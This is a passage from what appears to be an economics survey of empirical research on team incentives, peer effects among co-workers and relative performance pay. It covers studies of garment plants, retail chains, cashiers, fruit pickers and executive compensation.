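| Nothing, but individual ratings are costly | No | No | No |

The explanations in the first five rows all predict related results under team pay. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a change in pay without a change in the work, or a change in who can see whom without a change in pay, and few studies have either.

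### Similar firms that evaluate people differently

The survey chapter *Human Resource Management and Productivity* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2010) reports that 47% of American workers had some group incentive in 2006. Profit sharing covered 38% of workers, gain-sharing 27% and share ownership 18%. By comparison, about 14% of prime-age American men received a bonus, commission or piece rate in 1998, though this figure comes from a different survey and is not strictly comparable.

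Much of this group pay gives employees little reason to work harder. If a company with 1,000 employees divides a tenth of its profit equally among them, an employee who earns it an extra $100 gets one cent. These schemes may have other purposes, such as letting pay fall in bad years. A link between wages and profits does not prove that a company uses incentive pay. Bloom and Van Reenen point out that the link could arise because unions bargain for a share of profits, or because a company hires more skilled people when demand is strong.

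More specific evidence comes from a survey of management practices that Bloom and Van Reenen began in 2004. Li and Yang claim that it supports their prediction about cheaper data processing. They compare firms that reward employees for individual contributions with firms that base pay on the results of a shift or plant. They report that individual rewards are more common where firms have better access to information technology, other things being equal.

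For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007), interviewers telephoned plant managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They asked open questions, such as how the bonus system worked, and scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eighteen practices. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did not know how well the firms were performing. Differences between firms in the same country and industry accounted for 56% of the variation in firms' average scores, so similar firms manage people very differently.

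Those differences may have causes other than information technology. Firms with weak competitors scored lower, as did family firms that had passed from father to eldest son, and together these two factors accounted for about half of the worst-managed firms. Bloom and Van Reenen note that better practices take more of a manager's time and involve harder decisions about pay. A firm may therefore pay a plant-wide bonus because individual ratings cost too much, as in Li and Yang's model, or because a manager under little pressure prefers not to make them.

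Differences in skill could also explain a link between computers and individual evaluation. Rigorous appraisals are less useful when workers are unskilled and much alike, and firms with more graduates scored higher on managing people. If such firms also buy more computers, computers and individual evaluation would be linked even if neither caused the other.

The published tests of technology concern a different question, whether good management merely reflects good equipment. Among the 181 firms with data on computers per employee, controlling for computers reduced the estimated link between management and productivity only slightly, from 0.088 to 0.084. Bloom and Van Reenen explain that measures of technology are not strongly correlated with good management. This does not contradict Li and Yang, because overall management quality is not the same as the choice between individual and group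 evaluation. Scores for single practices are also noisy, with measurement error making up 42% of their variation. Li and Yang say the role of information technology in these findings has yet to be established.

### Does team pay raise output?

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003) studied a garment plant that moved from individual piece rates to group piece rates over three years. Productivity rose by 14% on average. It should have fallen if free riding had been the main effect, since each worker now kept only a fraction of the pay for an extra garment.

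However, the plant changed the work along with the pay. Under the old system, each sewer repeated one operation on a pile of parts. In the new teams, a few sewers worked side by side and could move to wherever work was backing up. So the increase may have come from the new way of working, which group pay supported by giving sewers a reason to help each other.

The plant's most productive workers tended to join teams first, although many earned less as a result. This suggests they valued something about teamwork besides the pay. Among teams of equal average ability, those with a wider range of abilities produced more, as one would expect if the better sewers taught the others. Both findings fit models in which workers help each other better than they fit the argument that group pay spares firms from rating workers individually, because the plant had been counting each worker's output for years.

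A field experiment can change pay without changing the work. In *Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017), randomly selected sales teams at a retail chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees received a bonus. Sales rose by 3%, as did the number of customers served, so the teams sold more by serving more people rather than by selling more to each. Every dollar of bonus generated $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit.

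Each shop had about seven employees, so each employee was tempted to free ride. The free-rider theorem predicts too little effort in this case, but not zero effort. Friebel and colleagues find that complementary efforts were important and that peer pressure did little to overcome free riding. At least in these shops, this supports team production rather than mutual monitoring as the reason for the bonus.

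The experiment compared a team bonus with no bonus, so it shows that team pay can be profitable but not that it beats individual pay. The chain also had no measure of what each salesperson contributed, so it is closer to Holmström's team model than to the case of independent agents.

A later experiment in a Dutch retail chain had weaker results. Delfgaauw, Dur, Onemu and Sol (2022) introduced a short-term team incentive in a random selection of 122 stores. The estimated increase in sales was 1.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was larger in stores whose staff were already close-knit, which suggests that social ties help teams limit free riding. However, these ties were not randomly assigned, so close-knit stores may have differed in other ways. The incentive did not make staff more close-knit.

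The closest test of team pay for independent agents took place at an American call centre that sells television, phone and internet services. Callers reach the salespeople at random, so nobody can take a colleague's best customers, and pay normally depends on individual results. In the experiment, some pairs met briefly to discuss how they sold, some were offered a reward for raising their joint sales, and some had both the meeting and the reward.

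The meetings raised sales during the experiment and afterwards, especially for people with a high-performing partner. The joint reward raised sales only while it lasted, and added little when combined with the meetings. Even without the joint reward, workers shared what they knew once the company had given them a partner and a time to talk, whereas in the simplest model of help, people who earn nothing from a colleague's success do not help at all. Sharing information may take so little effort that a firm can organise it without paying for it, unlike help that takes hours away from a person's own work.

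### Peers who do not share a bonus

Supermarket cashiers earn an hourly wage, so a faster colleague does not raise their pay. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2006) used scanner records to study what happened when highly productive cashiers joined a shift. They measured how fast each cashier usually worked. The shifts changed for reasons unrelated to how busy the store was, which avoids confusing the effect of a new colleague with that of a busy hour, when everyone looks fast.

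When the usual productivity of a cashier's colleagues was 10% higher, the cashier worked about 1.7% faster, and most of the gain came from slower workers. Cashiers sped up only when a productive newcomer could see them. If they had been imitating her, their speed should have depended on whether they could see her. They also did not respond to colleagues with whom they rarely shared a shift, as one would expect if they worried about what regular colleagues thought of them.

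Mas and Moretti estimate that the chain could have sold as much with about 124,000 fewer hours of work a year by mixing fast and slow cashiers on each shift. A firm can therefore use scheduling to benefit from a peer effect without changing pay, which agrees with the earlier finding that such effects alone do not call for linked pay. However, the cashiers were not technologically independent, because they all served the same queue. A slow cashier left more customers for the others, who therefore had a reason to object.

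Falk and Ichino (2006) hired students to stuff envelopes for a fixed payment, some alone and some in a room with one other person. The students in pairs had separate tasks and no shared reward, yet they produced about 16% more than those who worked alone. This is good evidence that a peer's presence can affect effort even when agents are independent, though a single afternoon's work may be weak evidence about jobs that last for years.

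Peers can also slow each other down. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2010) found that fruit pickers worked harder than usual beside more able friends and less hard beside less able ones. The more able pickers gave up about 10% of their earnings to stay closer to their friends' pace. All the pickers earned individual piece rates, so this cannot be a response to group pay. The finding also means that a firm cannot assume that putting friends together will raise output.

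IZA World of Labor's *Do social interactions in the workplace lead to productivity spillover among co-workers?* reviews the wider evidence and finds that productive colleagues tend to raise a worker's own productivity and wage, particularly in lower-skilled jobs. These estimates can be a poor guide to what a worker contributes to others. A star salesperson may take the best leads, which raises her own sales and lowers everyone else's. Someone who spends an hour helping a new recruit gets less of her own work done but makes the recruit more productive. IZA World of Labor's *Production spillovers* says that the usual estimates may miss such effects and that firms often pay workers too little for their indirect contribution.

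### Pay by comparison on a farm

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul had earlier studied what happens when pay depends on a comparison between colleagues. At first, a fruit farm paid a lower rate per kilo on days when the pickers' average productivity was higher. That scheme protected pickers from common shocks such as bad field conditions, but each picker's effort also reduced what the others earned. Midway through the 2002 season, the farm changed to ordinary piece rates. Bandiera and colleagues reported in 2005 that productivity was at least 50% higher under piece rates.

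Under the old scheme, the pickers had held back to avoid hurting each other, especially when they worked beside friends, but only when they could see one another. Friendship made no difference with a crop whose tall plants hid them from view. Concern for friends would have restrained them whether or not they could see each other, so the pattern suggests collusion like that in the models of repeated work. The farm changed everyone's pay at the same time, so the result depends on comparing two parts of a season, but a general improvement over the season would not explain why friendship and visibility mattered.

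Comparing teams can have different effects from comparing individuals. In a later experiment by the same three economists, pickers chose their own teams. When the farm began publishing a ranking of teams, average productivity fell by 14%, because the weakest teams produced less. When it added a prize for the best team, productivity rose by 24%, with the gain coming from the strongest teams. Both changes made pickers more likely to team up with people of similar ability instead of friends. Part of the effect of team incentives may therefore come from who joins which team rather than how hard a given team works.

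### Are executives paid relative to their rivals?

Chief executives should be a better case for relative pay than fruit pickers. Their companies face the same fuel prices, interest rates and recessions, and the executives cannot easily watch each other work. Gibbons and Murphy (1990) found evidence of relative pay in American data. Executives' pay revisions and chances of keeping their jobs were higher when their company did well and lower when its industry or the stock market did well.

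Later work was less favourable. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) looked at changes in performance that executives could not have caused, including changes in profits due to the oil price. Pay rose as much for a dollar of profit from luck as for any other dollar.

The theory allows some pay for luck, because the results of a few rivals measure a common shock imperfectly. In the earlier linear example, the best contract paid half as much for the shared shock as for an agent's own performance when there were two agents, and a tenth as much when there were ten. Oil companies have many competitors to compare themselves with, so imperfect measurement cannot easily explain why their executives were paid as much for luck as for performance.

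Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some executives in effect set their own pay. Companies with a large shareholder on the board rewarded luck less, which supports this view. But shareholders might want executives to respond to the oil price, as in Fleckinger and Kirkegaard's model. A study that treats the oil price as pure luck cannot rule this out, because executives may control their company's exposure to the price even if they can't control the price itself.

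An executive whose pay rises when rivals do badly may start a price war that lowers profits for all firms, including her own. Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) found that pay tended to rise with rivals' performance, especially in more competitive industries. Filtering out a common shock requires pay to fall as rivals do better, but the pattern they found makes sense if shareholders want to soften competition. Both motives may shape the same contract, so a weak relationship between pay and rivals' results does not prove that boards ignore common shocks.

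Published contracts reduce the need to infer how firms set pay. Gong, Li and Shin (2011) read the pay disclosures of large and medium-sized American companies for 2006 and found that about a quarter explicitly compared executives' performance with that of other firms.

Dismissals provide another test, because a board that filters out common shocks should not fire an executive for a bad year in the whole industry. Jenter and Kanaan (2015) examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. The probability of a forced departure doubled when industry performance fell from among the best to among the worst. Boards may be blaming executives for bad luck, but a downturn may also reveal more about an executive's ability than a boom does. If so, the industry's results affect how much the board learns from the company's own results, and simply subtracting them would discard useful information.
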